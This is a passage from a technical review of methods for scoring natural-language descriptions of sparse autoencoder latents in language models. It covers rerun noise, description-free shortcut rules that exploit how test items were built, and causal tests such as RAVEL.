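When Chanin also scored the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation of the average was 0.002. This implies that an individual latent's score changes by about 0.06 when the test is rerun, though the estimate is rough because it comes from five runs and a rounded figure. If it is right and the errors follow a bell curve, a latent whose true score is 0.05 higher than another's would score lower in more than a quarter of repeated tests. These errors matter when choosing the clearest latent but have almost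 no effect on the autoencoder's average score.

Averaging removes only errors that vary independently between latents. If a scorer is lenient towards every description, or a collection of texts makes every latent look clearer, averaging over more latents doesn't reduce the error. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, for example, averages over more than 200 latents still differed by up to 0.65 between the five draws. Chanin changed only the random seed, so the small standard deviation doesn't measure the effect of using a different explainer, scorer or collection of texts.

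A repeatable average score may also fail to distinguish autoencoders. Chanin trained four similar variants of one autoencoder three times each and measured them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between variants that clearly stood out from the differences between training runs and measurement points, and the description score was not one of them. Chanin also could not check the description score against known features, as the audit did for several other measures, because that check uses artificial activations, which come with no text to describe.

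Chen had the same difficulty comparing descriptions. The study scored 105 published descriptions of 49 latents to find the best one for each latent. When Chen split a set of test texts in half, the two halves gave different best descriptions for 25% of latents in one set and 31% in another. With about ten natural texts per latent, the scorer could not reliably identify the better description.

### Scoring without reading the description

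Even a perfectly repeatable score could measure the wrong thing. Chen examined fuzzing tests published on Neuronpedia, a website that displays latents with their descriptions. The tests covered 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small in 1,001 runs. In each run, a scorer judged the marked tokens in 20 active texts and five inactive ones.

The active texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth, central token, because the website's software had cut the texts out around that point. The software marked the strongly active tokens, so the centre almost always had a mark. In inactive texts, it placed marks at random positions generated from a fixed seed, and these almost never included the centre.

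Chen therefore tested a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had served as scorers reached 0.838 on the same items. Another rule, which used only the number of marks, reached 0.969. Active texts had an average of 1.9 marks, and inactive texts had 3.6.

The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and inferred which version the website had used. If that inference is wrong, the marks in inactive texts could be in other positions. If the marks were placed at random, 3.6 of them would cover the centre of a 17-token text about 21% of the time, and the rule would wrongly accept those texts. The rule's expected accuracy would then be 0.880, and it would beat the scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The result for the number of marks is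 more secure because it does not depend on their positions.

These results show that a simple rule could pass the test without the description, but not that the scorers used such a rule. Chen looked in the first 50 latents for cases where the rule gave the wrong answer. Each of three scorers had 11 active texts without a mark in the centre and five inactive texts with one. The rule would have rejected all 11 active texts and accepted all five inactive ones, but each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the active texts and rejected every inactive one. However, 16 items per scorer are too few to exclude some influence from the rule.

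It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on latents where the counting rule also worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. That could mean they used the count, or that sharply active latents are easier for both the scorers and the rule. Scorers do seem to rely on the descriptions, since randomly assigned descriptions scored almost exactly at chance in Paulo and colleagues' test.

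Other tests had different shortcuts. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the texts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive texts. A rule that checks for that mark scored 0.978 on items Chen built with the software. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, so neither rule can work there.

The older simulation tests list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 had not seen the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut. Most of the variation in activation lies within texts, but a prediction that gave every token its text's true average activation would still reach a correlation of 0.288. A simulator could therefore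 beat GPT-4's score by identifying the most active texts, without finding the right tokens.

Chen tested whether descriptions help predict activations when position does not, using new 64-token passages cut from ordinary web text. For each of 49 latents, about half the passages contained an activation at a random position, and the others were random. A commercial model called Jev predicted the activation of every token. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it received the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the latents. Predicting an activation at the same position for every latent gave at most 0.015. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, also did better with the right descriptions (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019).

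This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information that a scorer can use. However, the control used simulation, whereas the centre-token rule concerned fuzzing. Chen worked out how to build fuzzing items without the shortcut, by marking inactive texts in the same pattern as active ones, but did not test them.

The shortcuts also did not clearly change which latents scored best. Jev's average score on 49 latents was 0.478 with the website's centred texts and 0.331 with the natural passages, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The drop may not come from the shortcut alone, because the centred texts were also shorter and a larger share of them activated the latent. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside that of the best rule that ignores descriptions, as a null baseline for the test items.

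### Descriptions and causal effects

All the scores so far concern when a latent is active, but researchers often want to know what it does, for instance whether increasing its activation would make the model write about a certain subject. According to Chen, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that a description can have a high simulation score and still miss the neuron's causal role.

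In an extreme case, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent adds a direction that belongs to another latent. This changed each latent's effect on the model but not the description score, because the score tests only the counterpart of an early unit's filter. It ignores the decoder direction, which is the counterpart of the unit's basis function.

RAVEL, a causal test that Korznikov and colleagues also used, did detect the change. It starts with facts such as "Paris is in France". Researchers replace the values of selected latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Shuffling the decoder lowered Chanin's score on this test from 0.697 to 0.290, about the same as for an autoencoder with random weights (0.291).

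Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder did much better on RAVEL, scoring 0.641. The two results are compatible because the frozen encoder's decoder was trained to fit the encoder's random patterns of activity, whereas Chanin's random weights were not trained at all. RAVEL also learns which latents to replace and can replace many at once, so it measures whether some combination of latents can change a fact. A good score does not confirm the description of any one latent.

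The causal test is also less informative at some layers than at others. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues obtained 0.512 for a fully trained autoencoder and between 0.491 and 0.509 for all the partly random versions, so a causal test needs a null baseline as much as a description score does.

Knowing what individual latents respond to may not be enough to predict how they behave together. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026) added adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and found that changes in the set of active latents did not match people's judgments of the change in meaning. Paulo and colleagues' intervention test directly checks the causal effect of a single latent, but the four audits of 2026 did not examine how reliable the test's scores are.
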